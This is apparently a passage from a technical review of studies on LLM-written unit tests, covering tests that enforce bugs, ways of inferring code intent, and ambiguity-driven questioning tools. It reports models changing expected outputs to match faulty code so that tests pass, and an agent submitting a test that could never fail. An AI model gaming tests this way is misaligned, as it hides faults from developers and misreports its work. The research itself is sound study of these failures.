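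Suppose that `median` should return the textbook median, which is 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, but the existing code returns 3. A model writes 100 tests for this list, of which seventy expect 2.5 and thirty expect 3. The model has inferred the intent correctly most of the time, but only the thirty incorrect tests pass. A tool that keeps only passing tests will therefore keep only tests that enforce the fault. If the tool has the model revise failing tests instead, the model may change 2.5 to 3 in the other seventy.

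An experiment that keeps the failing tests can measure wrong inference separately from the effect of selection. To measure the effect of selection, an experiment would have to run the same model on the same faulty code twice, once with the selection rule and once without it. None of the studies below did this.

### Judging assertions about faulty code

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Codestral, which specialises in code, on code from 24 Java repositories. In one task, they gave a model a method and a test and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. They sometimes planted a fault in the method but left the correct assertion unchanged. A model that had correctly inferred the intent would accept the assertion with or without the fault.

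Given the whole class and its documentation, GPT-4o mini accepted 60.3% of the correct assertions when the method was correct and 46.6% when it was faulty. The other models' acceptance rates fell by 7 to 16 points. No tool filtered tests here, so the drop comes from the models' own judgement.

Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that models mainly capture a program's actual behaviour. The drop shows that behaviour influences them, but "mainly" seems too strong for these numbers, because the models judged assertions poorly even when the code was correct. DeepSeek V3, for example, rejected 45% of the correct assertions about such code. The study's wrong assertions were also left over from failed attempts to describe correct code and weren't chosen to match the planted faults. The experiment therefore can't show how often a model would approve an assertion that describes a bug.

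When the models wrote assertions themselves, they were given only correct code, for which actual and intended behaviour are the same. Their assertions scored up to 2.96% higher than those of EvoSuite, a tool that searches for useful test inputs and takes the expected outputs from the program's current behaviour. The score was based on how many small, deliberately planted faults each set of tests detected.

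That advantage is compatible with a tendency to copy behaviour, because the faults in this comparison were introduced after the tests were written. A test that records correct behaviour in detail is good at detecting later faults. If the code was already faulty when the model read it, an equally detailed test could require the faulty behaviour.

### Tests from faulty and repaired code

Zhao and colleagues isolated wrong inference more directly. They took 318 Java methods from Defects4J, each with a real bug and its repair, and had 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, write tests. They ran two of the models both with and without extended reasoning, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration wrote tests from the faulty method and, separately, from the repaired one. The researchers ran every test on both versions and counted the failures instead of discarding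 them.

| Code the model saw | Tests that enforced the fault | Tests that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Repaired | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Most tests did not distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code, often because they used inputs on which the two versions agree. Among the tests that did, 57% enforced the fault when the model had seen the faulty code, compared with 5% when it had seen the repaired code. Seeing the bug therefore had a large effect, but models that saw it still recovered the intended behaviour in the other 43% of these tests.

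*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) had already compared tests written from correct and incorrect code. Zhao and colleagues object that it counted every test that passed on faulty code as evidence that the code had misled the model. In their own data, about 94% of such tests also passed on the repaired code, so there was nothing wrong with them.

A request for unit tests can reasonably mean "record what this code does", so a model could write tests that enforce a fault without having any view about the intent. Zhao and colleagues tried a request that ruled this reading out, telling the model to look for mistakes first and then write tests as if those mistakes had been fixed. When the model could still see the code, 3.85% of the tests enforced the fault, almost exactly as before.

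They also measured how strongly the code in the request favoured each finished test, using the average log-probability per token:

S(T, C) = (1/|T|) Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here C is the code, t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the test T, and |T| is the number of tokens. When DeepSeek-V3 computed the scores, fault-enforcing tests averaged −1.21 after the faulty code and −1.31 after the repaired code. The average for fault-revealing tests rose from −1.30 to −1.23. Other developers' models had written the tests, and no test had to pass, so the shift must come from the code. The shift is weaker evidence about inferred intent, because a test that matches the code above it may just be easier to predict.

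Models that wrote a larger share of fault-revealing tests from repaired code also tended to write a larger share of fault-enforcing tests from faulty code (r = 0.72). Reasoning models enforced the fault in 4.61% of their tests, compared with 2.94% for the others. A model that reads code closely will also describe a bug accurately, and unless it recognises the bug as a bug, it will write a test that enforces it.

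### Asking for the code first and the tests second

Someone using a coding assistant may ask for a function and then, in the same conversation, for tests for it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) simulated this with five models: Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the mini versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They gathered incorrect solutions that models had written for three collections of Python tasks, including an extended version of HumanEval. For each task they kept the solution that failed the fewest reference tests, so that the faults would be hard to find.

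The models' tests detected about 14% of the faults when the faulty solution was part of the conversation, and 25% when the models started a new conversation with the task description but no solution, correct or faulty. The models had to revise a test only when it didn't compile, so selecting tests that passed can't explain the gap.

In both arrangements, the models had a task description of what the programmer wanted, but the faulty code still influenced the tests. In a related comparison, a model given the faulty code and the description detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than one given the code alone. This is a worse failure than wrongly guessing an unstated intent, because the intent was in the request.

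The researchers also counted how often a test used an input on which the faulty and correct solutions behave differently, whatever output the test expected. Tests written from the description alone were often less likely to use such an input than tests written with the code visible, but they detected more faults. Seeing the code apparently helped the models find revealing inputs but led them to expect the wrong outputs. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap.

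Even 25% is low. The faults were subtle mistakes that models had made while working from the same descriptions. A model that misreads a description when writing code may well misread it the same way when writing tests.

### Tests for faulty pull requests

In an established project, a generated test may stay in use for years. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied what happens to such tests when the code they describe is wrong. They used 145 *pull requests* (sets of changes a developer proposes for a project) from three Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote all the tests.

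1. The researchers planted 60,780 faults in or near the code that the pull requests had changed, for instance by altering a comparison or a constant.
2. They ran each project's own tests and dropped the faults that those tests detected, on the grounds that a developer would have noticed them.
3. They showed the model the original and faulty functions side by side and gave it up to eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. They dropped any fault for which it failed, since some planted changes make no observable difference.
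4. For each remaining fault, the model received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between them. It wrote a test covering the changed lines and had up to six turns to make the test pass on the faulty code.
5. They ran the test on the faulty code and on the intended code, and put it in one of four classes.

This left 16,416 tests, each paired with one fault:

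| Class | On the faulty code | On the intended code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The percentages are shares of these 16,416 tests, not of the 60,780 faults. In each project, fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. At least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test in 92 of the 145 pull requests. The exact shares are uncertain because a few pull requests contributed heavily. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the fault-enforcing share runs from 8.4% to 26.2%.

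One of the SciPy faults reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that expects this error. The same test could have come about in two ways. The model may have wrongly inferred that the error was intended, though hardly anyone would want a function to fail on its default settings. Or it may have first written a test that expected the call to succeed, then changed the expectation when the test failed, because its instructions were to make the test pass.

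The same uncertainty affects the overall figures, and Charoosaei and colleagues say that both causes contribute. They kept the tests that still failed after the six turns, and all the fault-revealing tests come from that group. If they had discarded those tests, as existing tools do, no fault-revealing tests would be left, and fault-enforcing tests would make up 21% of the remaining tests in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

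Zhao and colleagues put no pressure on their models to make tests pass, and the models wrote 1.3 fault-enforcing tests for every fault-revealing one, compared with 3.5 to 6.5 here. Selection and revision could explain much of that difference, but the models, languages and kinds of fault also differ.

Most failing tests are wrong, which gives tool developers a practical reason to discard them. Of the tests that failed on the faulty code in this study, only 11–14% revealed the fault, and the rest also failed on the intended code. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend that tools report a failing test as a possible fault, but at these rates a developer would have to look through seven to nine reports to find one real fault, even though the researchers had made sure that every piece of code contained one.

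### How long the tests last

Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 of the fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests, planting the same fault again in each new version of the code. At the end, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because a developer had rewritten the faulty code. Where the fault could still be planted, at least 99.5% of the tests still enforced it.

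This persistence is less surprising given that neither the fault nor the test changed and nobody in the simulation was looking for mistakes. The 83–91% range mostly measures how seldom developers rewrote the relevant lines during a typical period of four to nine months. It doesn't measure how long a test that enforces a fault would last in a project whose users complain about the fault.

More worryingly, the projects' own tests missed most of the planted faults. A test written by the developers failed on the planted fault at some later point in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit. In a deliberately harsh simulation, the researchers let up to 24 faults build up in one codebase. The generated tests still enforced 83–92% of the faults at the end, while the developers' tests individually detected only 14–30%.

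A developer who later fixes one of these faults will see a test fail and have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. The developer may take the test as evidence that somebody wanted the old behaviour, although nobody ever did.

These faults were artificial, and the researchers found that many of the ones the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. They suggest that stronger models might write tests that enforce more faults, because such models more reliably follow the instruction to produce a passing test. The correlation in Zhao and colleagues' data is consistent with this, but nobody has repeated the pull-request experiment with a larger model.

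### Writing oracles from requirements alone

A model that never sees the faulty code can't copy its behaviour. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) gave five models a requirement in ordinary English, the method's name, and its input and output types. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3, Qwen3-Coder, Gemma 3n and Mistral 7B. Each wrote Java code to compute the expected output, in effect a reference version. The requirements concerned 10 real bugs in Commons Lang.

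Ma and Eisty compared the results with their own reference oracle. On average across the bugs, DeepSeek-V3's oracles agreed with it on 89% of the test cases and Mistral 7B's on 66%. All the models except Gemma 3n agreed slightly more often with the reference oracle than with the actual program, as one would hope from models that had seen only the requirement.

The study is a small pilot, and its design makes the task easier than usual. Ma and Eisty wrote each requirement by hand after comparing the faulty code with its repair, so they already knew which behaviour was in question. A team that could write such a requirement beforehand might not have made the mistake. Ma and Eisty also didn't test the same models with the faulty code visible, so the study can't show how much hiding the code helped.

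Even with these requirements, some details were hard to recover. None of the five models did well on a function that chooses a number type based on how many digits the input has. The requirement for this function was vague about the thresholds. Someone could have taken the thresholds from the code, and most of those values would probably have been right.

### What hiding the code costs

Code is evidence of intent even when it contains a mistake. If the body of `median` is hidden, the model has only its prior and would write tests that expect 2.5. It couldn't repeat the mistake of a forgotten branch, but it also couldn't notice that the programmer may have chosen the upper median on purpose, which was the more probable intention in the earlier example.

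Zhao and colleagues measured this cost on their 318 faulty methods. They removed the body of the method, the surrounding class staying visible, and in some conditions replaced it with a description that the same model had written from the faulty code. The figures are averages over the 13 configurations:

| What the model received | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests | Methods whose bug a test revealed |
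|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 138 | 104 | 45 |
| The code and a description | 146 | 122 | 52 |
| Neither | 64 | 95 | 55 |
| Only a description | 113 | 187 | 73 |
| Only a description, written after looking for mistakes | 87 | 230 | 87 |

Hiding the method's body cut the number of fault-enforcing tests by more than half, but it also reduced the number of fault-revealing ones. Only 57% of the tests written without the body passed on at least one version of the method, compared with 81% when the model had a description. The rest expected behaviour that neither version has. Without the body, the models were often guessing at details of the project.

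A description of the code keeps some of the evidence but omits the exact faulty lines, much as in Differential Prompting. The description has to replace the code to be useful, since giving the model both was little better than giving it the code alone.

Whether the tests reveal the bug then depends on whether the description contains it. One method in the study put text into a web page without *escaping* it, which means converting characters that have a special meaning in HTML. The first description said that the text "should be properly escaped", as if the caller should do it, and led to three fault-enforcing tests and no fault-revealing ones. When the model had to look for missing steps first, its description said that the method does the escaping, which led to five fault-revealing tests. Both descriptions divide the work between a method and its callers sensibly, and only the repair shows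 which division the developers intended.

Two of the models each described 318 methods after looking for mistakes in them, and one of the researchers and an outside annotator read all 636 descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the corrected behaviour for 62% of the methods, repeated the bug for 15%, and did neither for 23%. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 47%, 21% and 32%. These are unusually direct measurements of how often a model recovers the intent behind real faulty code. They may overstate the models' success, because the bugs and their repairs have been public for years, and because the instructions told the models to look for mistakes in methods that all contained one.

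A model told to look for mistakes can also report ones that don't exist. The share of tests that failed on both the faulty and the repaired code rose from about 16% to 18% with this kind of description. For `median`, a model with these instructions would very likely report the missing branch for even-length lists, even if the programmer had left it out on purpose.

### Copying the bug or reading it away

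A model can copy a bug into its tests, or it can miss the bug and read the code as if it were correct. These are opposite mistakes, and the same model can make both. Haroon and colleagues' models wrote thousands of tests that expected what a program did before an edit, while the models in this section often expected what the faulty code did. The studies suggest some conditions under which each mistake occurs, but no experiment has varied the conditions systematically.

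A model tends to read a familiar program such as `gcd` as if its bug weren't there. When a rule exists only in one project, the model hasn't learned what the code should do, so it has to infer the right output mainly from the code itself. If that code applies a discount after 12 months when the company wanted 24, the model has no evidence of a mistake.

The kind of mistake probably matters too, because a wrong letter conflicts with the lines around it, while a missing step often leaves code that is consistent and looks complete, as in `median` and the method that didn't escape its text. Close reading doesn't help much with an omission, and it may make a model more confident that the code is deliberate.

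Running the tests pushes a model towards copying the code's behaviour into them. A model that has misread a loop can still give the intended output as the expected one. If the test then fails and the model has been told to make it pass, it will change the expected output to match the code, even though its first guess about the intent was right.

The programmer is also more likely to learn of a bug if the model overlooks it and writes a test for the intended behaviour, because that test fails when somebody runs it. A test that expects the buggy behaviour passes, so the programmer has no reason to check the test until somebody fixes the code.

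## When the code fits several intentions

Even a model that read every line of `median` accurately could not determine what the programmer wanted, because two intentions fit the code. The earlier calculation gave them probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36. How a tool should handle such ambiguity depends partly on what caused it.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Two specifications can agree on every observed case. If a project's tests and data contain only odd-length lists, the textbook median and the upper median give the same result, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. A list such as 1, 2, 3, 4 will, because its textbook median is 2.5 and its upper median is 3. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't identify a goal, so somebody has to say which output they want.

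In other cases, there is no intention to recover. The programmer may never have thought about what `median` should do with an empty list. If a tool asks, the programmer may give a sensible answer, but will have decided it on the spot. If the tool instead reports, without asking, that the programmer "intended" a crash, it is reporting an intention that never existed.

Code can also have several authors, or one author whose requirements changed. Suppose one person wrote `median` for a survey with exactly five answers per question, a second reused it for waiting times, and a third added a docstring about averaging the two middle values. Each may have had a clear intention. The project's version history can show who wrote which part and when, but it can't combine their intentions into one. Finding out who is now responsible for the function is then more useful than asking what "the programmer"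 wanted.

Code written by a language model raises a further problem, because it isn't obvious whose intent a reader should be inferring. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. It could also mean dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A typical model writes:

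```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

This code follows the first reading and also keeps the numbers in their original order. If a person had written it, a reader might take `dict.fromkeys` as a sign that order mattered, since the more obvious `set` doesn't preserve it. But the person who made the request may never have thought about order, and the model may have used `dict.fromkeys` only because the call is common in its training text.

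When a model wrote the code from a short request, the intent that matters is the requester's, because they will use the result and can say whether it is wrong. The code is weak evidence of that intent, since it shows only how the model interpreted the request. The original request is better evidence, if anyone kept it. Assumptions about errors also change, because the person may have neither forgotten a missing branch nor chosen to omit it. If the same model later reads the function to infer its purpose, it will probably accept its own earlier interpretation.

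### LookupDict

The testing agent that Maaz and colleagues ran on 100 Python packages produced one report on `LookupDict`, a class in requests, a library for fetching web pages. `LookupDict` is a subclass of `dict`, Python's built-in dictionary. A subclass inherits everything from its parent that it doesn't replace, and programmers usually expect it to work wherever the parent does. The agent relied on that expectation and on the class's name, tested whether `LookupDict` behaved like a dictionary, and found that it didn't.

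A user had already complained about the same behavior in a GitHub issue. The user had stored the number 700 under the key `my_code` in the library's table of status codes. The table then listed `my_code` among its keys, but looking it up returned nothing. Another user explained that the class stores new entries in the dictionary but looks for them among the object's attributes, which are stored separately.

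According to Maaz and colleagues, the maintainer replied that the class was not meant to work like a dictionary. The issue also quotes an earlier reply from the project's discussions, which said that `LookupDict` "absolutely includes all of the dict methods" and replaces only the lookup. The two replies may be compatible, since a class can have all the methods without any guarantee that they work together. But someone who found only the earlier reply would have had written support for the agent's expectation.

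So the agent's guess was reasonable, and a human reader had made it independently. But according to the earlier reply, requests itself doesn't use the extra dictionary functions, which was some evidence against the guess. The agent's instructions included checking how other code uses its target. If it had given this evidence more weight, it might have dropped the report or phrased it as a question.

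The maintainer's answer establishes what the project supports. It is weaker evidence of what the original author wanted, because a maintainer who doesn't want to rework an old class has a reason to call its behaviour intended. The project's current position matters more when deciding whether a tool should file a report.

### easter()

The second disputed report concerned dateutil, a Python library for working with dates. Its `easter()` function takes a year and one of three methods. The dateutil documentation describes method 1 as the original calculation in the Julian calendar, which most countries have replaced with the Gregorian calendar. Method 2 does the same calculation, then converts the date to the Gregorian calendar. Method 3, the default, gives the Western date of Easter.

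The agent assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday. For the year 2480, method 1 returned 19 April, which was a Friday according to Python, and method 2 returned 5 May, a Sunday. The Julian and Gregorian calendars are 16 days apart that year, so 19 April in the Julian calendar is the same day as 5 May in the Gregorian. Python's date objects always use the Gregorian calendar, so they gave the wrong weekday for the Julian date.

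Maaz and colleagues report that the maintainers said the behaviour was intended because of the different calendars, and agreed that it was confusing. Both parts of that answer seem right, because the function returns the date its documentation describes, but in a form that invites a mistake. This outcome doesn't fit well into a count of valid and invalid reports, even though the report gave the maintainers useful information about their design.

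Other parts of the agent's report were wrong. It called 5 May too late for Easter, but that limit applies to the Western date, and method 2 can give dates in May, according to a comment in the source code. It reported a possible fault in "certain edge cases", but for every year from 1583 to 2099, method 1 returns a date that is not a Sunday in Python's calendar. The agent's proposed repair would have raised an error for all those years. The test printed in the report could not have failed, because its assertions are inside a block that catches every ordinary exception, including failed assertions. The separate script for reproducing the problem did show the Friday.

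A better property would have been that methods 1 and 2 describe the same day once the difference between the calendars is added. This follows from the documentation, and it holds for 2480. The agent needed to consider a second explanation for the Friday before deciding that the calculation was faulty. More evidence wouldn't have helped much, because the agent had already read the documentation.

In 2002, the developers of PHP, a programming language used for websites, handled a related request about their Easter function by adding an optional setting that lets the caller choose the calendar. They left the default behaviour unchanged. When users want different things from the same function, giving them an explicit choice can work better than deciding which of them is right.

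### How often maintainers call a reported bug intended

Two cases can't show how common such disputes are. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports submitted to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. The share of reports with AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. One reason they recorded for rejecting a report was that it described expected behaviour. Others included misuse, failure to reproduce the problem and incorrect claims, and a report could have several reasons.

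The study's overall validity rates combine all these reasons, so they don't measure how often a reporter misjudged the intent. Carefully screened reports give a rough upper limit on that rate. Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of their own about bugs that AI had discovered. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected 2 and had not yet decided on the other 14. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, maintainers had ruled on 68 new reports and rejected 3. Even if every rejected report described intended behaviour, reporters misjudged the intent in only about 5% of the decided reports in each study.

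The true rate for unscreened reports is probably higher. Reviewers found that a much larger share of the reports from the agent behind `LookupDict` and `easter()` were invalid, though the study doesn't report how often intent was the reason. The undecided reports could also differ from the decided ones, since maintainers may put off answering when it is unclear what the code should do.

Liu and colleagues also found that the odds of a report being valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce the problem. Help with writing the report made no such difference. Reproducing a problem is good protection against imaginary failures, but it doesn't settle whether the programmer intended the behavior, as with the Friday in 2480, which anyone can reproduce.

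### Measuring ambiguity

A tool would ideally notice that a function is ambiguous before it files a report. One way is to sample several guesses about the intent and measure how much they disagree:

1. Ask a model many times what the function is for, with a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Turn each answer into a program.
3. Run all the programs on the same inputs, and put programs that always give the same outputs into one group.
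4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Grouping by output means that two descriptions count as the same intention if they lead to the same results, whatever their wording. *Entropy* measures how evenly the samples are spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the samples in group k. The result is 0 bits if every sample is in one group and 1 bit if two groups are equally large. Suppose that 20 samples for `median` come out like this (the counts are invented):

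| Intention | Samples | Share | Output for 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook median | 12 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Upper median | 6 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Lower median | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

In the third group, the programmer wanted the lower of the two middle values but chose the wrong position. The entropy is about 1.30 bits, compared with a maximum of 1.58 for three groups.

The entropy depends on which inputs are tested. If they are all odd-length lists, all 20 programs agree and the entropy is 0. Adding the empty list may split the groups further because programs can raise different errors, and this increases the entropy even if the choice of error doesn't matter to anyone. The result also depends on the number of samples, since an intention with a true share of 10% has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 samples.

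### Why low entropy can mislead

The samples all come from the same model, so they can all be wrong in the same way. *From Context to Intent* (Li, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model has to complete the function `serialize_data`, which converts data to text for storage or transmission. The model writes code for JSON, the most common format for this. But a version label in the surrounding code, `v1`, implies that the output has to be XML, an older format, so that legacy systems can read it. A model that overlooks the label in one sample may overlook it in all 20. Every program would then produce JSON, and the entropy would be 0.

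Entropy thus measures how much the samples disagree, not how likely they are to be wrong. High entropy is a good reason to ask the programmer. Low entropy is only a weak reason not to ask, and before relying on it, a developer would have to check that the model's confidence is calibrated for this kind of code.

Sampling from several models should help somewhat. Lahiri describes a request as likely to be ambiguous where different models or agents would write code that behaves differently. But different models learn from much of the same public code, so they probably share many tendencies. Changing the model's context may be a better check. If the guesses change when a tool adds the rest of the file or the function's call sites, the first samples agreed only because they all lacked that information.

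### Choosing a question

The groups also show which question would help most. For the samples above, a tool could ask, "Should `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` return 2.5?" If the programmer says yes, only the 12 programs that compute the textbook median remain. If the programmer says no, the other 8 remain, and they still don't all behave the same way.

The information in the answer is the entropy of the answer itself. With a 0.6 chance of a yes and a 0.4 chance of a no, this is

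−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits

so on average about a third of a bit of uncertainty is left. Asking whether the output should be 3 would yield 0.88 bits, and asking whether it should be 2 would yield 0.47. The best yes-or-no question is the one that divides the samples most evenly. An open question ("What should `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` return?") separates all three groups at once and yields the full 1.30 bits, provided that the programmer answers it correctly.

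### TiCoder

TiCoder, which its developers first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), asks questions of this kind. It starts from a request instead of existing code. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test with the highest score on this measure:

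score = min(passing, failing) / max(passing, failing)

Here "passing" and "failing" are the numbers of programs that pass and fail the test. A test that splits 20 programs 12 to 8 scores 0.67, one that splits them 18 to 2 scores 0.11, and one that every program passes scores 0. This score ranks the tests in the same order as the calculation in bits. The user says whether the test is right, wrong or undefined. If the answer is "right" or "wrong", TiCoder drops the programs that conflict with it.

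*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a request for a function that accepts "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The paper's system, TiCoder, would ask the user whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`. The user wants exactly two sequences and says no, so TiCoder removes the programs that allow three. Few users would think to mention that case in advance, but the question is easy to answer.

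The researchers tested this with 15 Python programmers. Each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each, and had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. The first assistant showed all five. Programmers judged two tests as right or wrong with the second assistant, and gave the correct outputs of the same tests with the third. Both assistants then removed the suggestions that didn't fit the answers.

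| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suggestions, no questions | 40% | 328 s | 45.5 |
| Judge a proposed output | 84% | 284 s | 28.0 |
| Supply the output | 64% | 254 s | 29.5 |

The increase from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the increase to 64% was not. Answering the questions didn't make the tasks take longer overall. These results are encouraging, but each percentage comes from about 15 answers. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, although the study's table lists nine of the 15 as academics. The researchers had also chosen tests that removed at least one wrong suggestion. The programmers worked from a task description, so the study measured how well they could apply a stated intent, not whether questions help people work out what they want.

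One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When the assistant proposed 0 as the answer for 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone agreed. When programmers had to supply the answer themselves, half incorrectly wrote 3. Open questions can therefore produce worse answers, even though they can yield more information in theory.

It is unclear how the programmers would have responded if the assistant had proposed 3. They rejected the wrong outputs it proposed in another task, but those were easier to spot. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might not always catch a wrong proposal. They consider an option to skip a question essential because a wrong answer in this design removes the correct program.

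A larger test of TiCoder used four models and two sets of programming exercises, with answers to its questions taken from the correct solutions. Within five questions, the share of exercises for which the top suggestion was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. Because those answers were always right, this is the gain that users could achieve if they answered every question correctly.

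The same method could work for existing code. A tool could write a reference version for each plausible intention, search for an input on which the versions differ, and ask the programmer about that input. For `median`, it should show the list and the possible outputs without marking which one the current code returns, since programmers may favour the answer that saves them work.

### Offering candidate descriptions

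Li, Li and colleagues let the developer choose between descriptions instead of outputs. Their system completes a function that has a name and arguments but no body or docstring. It first examines the names, then the code earlier in the file, and identifies what that code already does and what is still missing. From this it writes three candidate docstrings. The developer can pick one or change a few words, and the system then writes the function.

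They measured the benefit on 1,211 functions from real projects by counting how often the first completion passed the project's tests. The figures for a 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder were:

| What the model did before writing the code | Passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.3% |
| Wrote a docstring, with no special training | 21.0% |
| Reasoned about the context and wrote a docstring, after training to do so | 29.5% |
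| The same, with a user picking one of three docstrings | 30.1% |
| The same, with the user also editing a few words | 31.7% |
| Received the real docstring | 34.3% |

Asking the model to state the intent made no difference, but training it on 40,000 examples of such reasoning closed more than half the gap to its result with the real docstring. This suggests that the preceding code contained much evidence of intent that the model hadn't used before training.

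Letting a simulated user choose among the three candidates added less than one point. The simulated user was a program that picked the candidate most similar in meaning to the real docstring and made edits by copying words from it. The gain may have been small because this was a poor way to choose, or because the candidates were usually too similar for the choice to matter. Similar candidates would be unsurprising from a single model sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which might, for example, describe `median` all three times as "return the median of the list".

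A description can cover a whole function at once, while a test covers only one input. But a developer can agree to the word "median" without noticing how the function handles a list with an even number of values. Showing each description with an input for which it implies a different output from the others would keep the description's broad coverage and make such cases easier to notice.

### Confirmed and unconfirmed intent

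Some parts of an inferred intent are more doubtful than others. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) presents ProofRover, a system for the language Dafny that keeps the doubtful parts separate. A language model writes both a program and a formal specification from the same request, and a verifier checks whether they match. If they don't, ProofRover sorts the facts expressed by the program and specification into *hard intent* and *soft intent*. Hard intent consists of the facts on which the two agree, along with basic rules of the language and anything the user has marked as trusted. The rest is soft intent, which remains unconfirmed, and ProofRover may change it to resolve the conflict.

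In one example, the request was for a function that finds the first odd number in an array. The program returned the position of that number, or −1 if there was none. The specification required the returned position always to hold an odd number, which is impossible if every number is even. Under both the program and the specification, all the numbers before the returned position are even, so ProofRover kept that as hard intent. It then weakened the requirement for an odd number so that it applied only when the result was a valid position.

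The repaired specification no longer conflicts with the program, but it permits any invalid position as the result when there is no odd number. The request didn't cover this case. Neither the program nor the specification shows which result the user wanted, but a trusted test can. If the user's test requires −1, ProofRover adds that requirement to the specification. If the test requires the negative of the array's length instead, ProofRover changes both the program and the specification.

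Mirchev and colleagues tried ProofRover on 60 small programs that didn't match their specifications. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the highest temperature setting, it brought 30 of them into agreement, compared with 14 for a simple repair request and 24 for a more detailed one. Agreement alone did little to make the specifications more precise, as their average score on Lahiri's measure of completeness rose only from 0.48 to 0.51. In a separate collection, where ProofRover also had to satisfy a test, the average rose from 0.27 to 0.88 for the programs it aligned. However, it aligned only about 30% of the collection, barely more than the simpler methods did.

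These results support using a person's answers as the fixed part of the intent. Agreement between the program and the specification is weaker evidence, because the same model wrote both from the same request. If it misread "remove duplicates" in both, the misreading would become hard intent, and ProofRover would preserve it during the repair. A tool should therefore record whether a fact is supported by a person's answer or only by a second piece of generated text.

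### Asking, abstaining and proceeding

A tool that has to act can use its best guess, ask someone, or leave the matter alone. Let p be the probability that the best guess is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong one, c the cost of the interruption, and q the probability that the person gives a wrong answer. If the tool follows whatever answer it gets, asking is cheaper than guessing when

c + qL < (1 − p)L

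Suppose that a wrong assumption about `median` would waste an hour of somebody's time, a question takes five minutes, and one answer in 20 is wrong. With p at 0.64, guessing loses 21.6 minutes on average and asking loses 8, so the tool should ask. With the docstring about averaging, p rose to 0.97. Guessing then loses less than two minutes on average, so the tool should proceed without asking.

If q is larger than 1 − p, asking is never worthwhile under this rule, however serious the mistake would be. q can be large, since half the programmers who had to supply the output for 1, 2, 4, 6 got it wrong. For a serious decision, the tool could treat the answer as further evidence instead of following it automatically, or ask about a second input as a check.

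Entropy alone is a poor trigger for questions because it doesn't reflect the consequences of a wrong guess. The samples might disagree only about the text of an error message, in which case the tool can proceed. Or 19 of 20 might agree while the other describes a function that deletes a customer's data under slightly different conditions, and the tool may need to ask despite the low entropy. A question is worthwhile only if some possible answer would change what the tool does next.

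A programmer using an assistant to edit a function is already thinking about that function, so a short question takes little effort to answer. The burden is far greater when an agent examines hundreds of modules and sends its questions to volunteers. Liu and colleagues report that the curl project ended its bug bounty in January 2026, after the share of reports it confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. The share recovered to about 16% by April, but by October the maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports, which also take time to handle. In Liu and colleagues' data, reports of bugs discovered by AI received 0.93 fewer actions from maintainers. An agent that leaves every question of intent to maintainers therefore can't count on getting answers.

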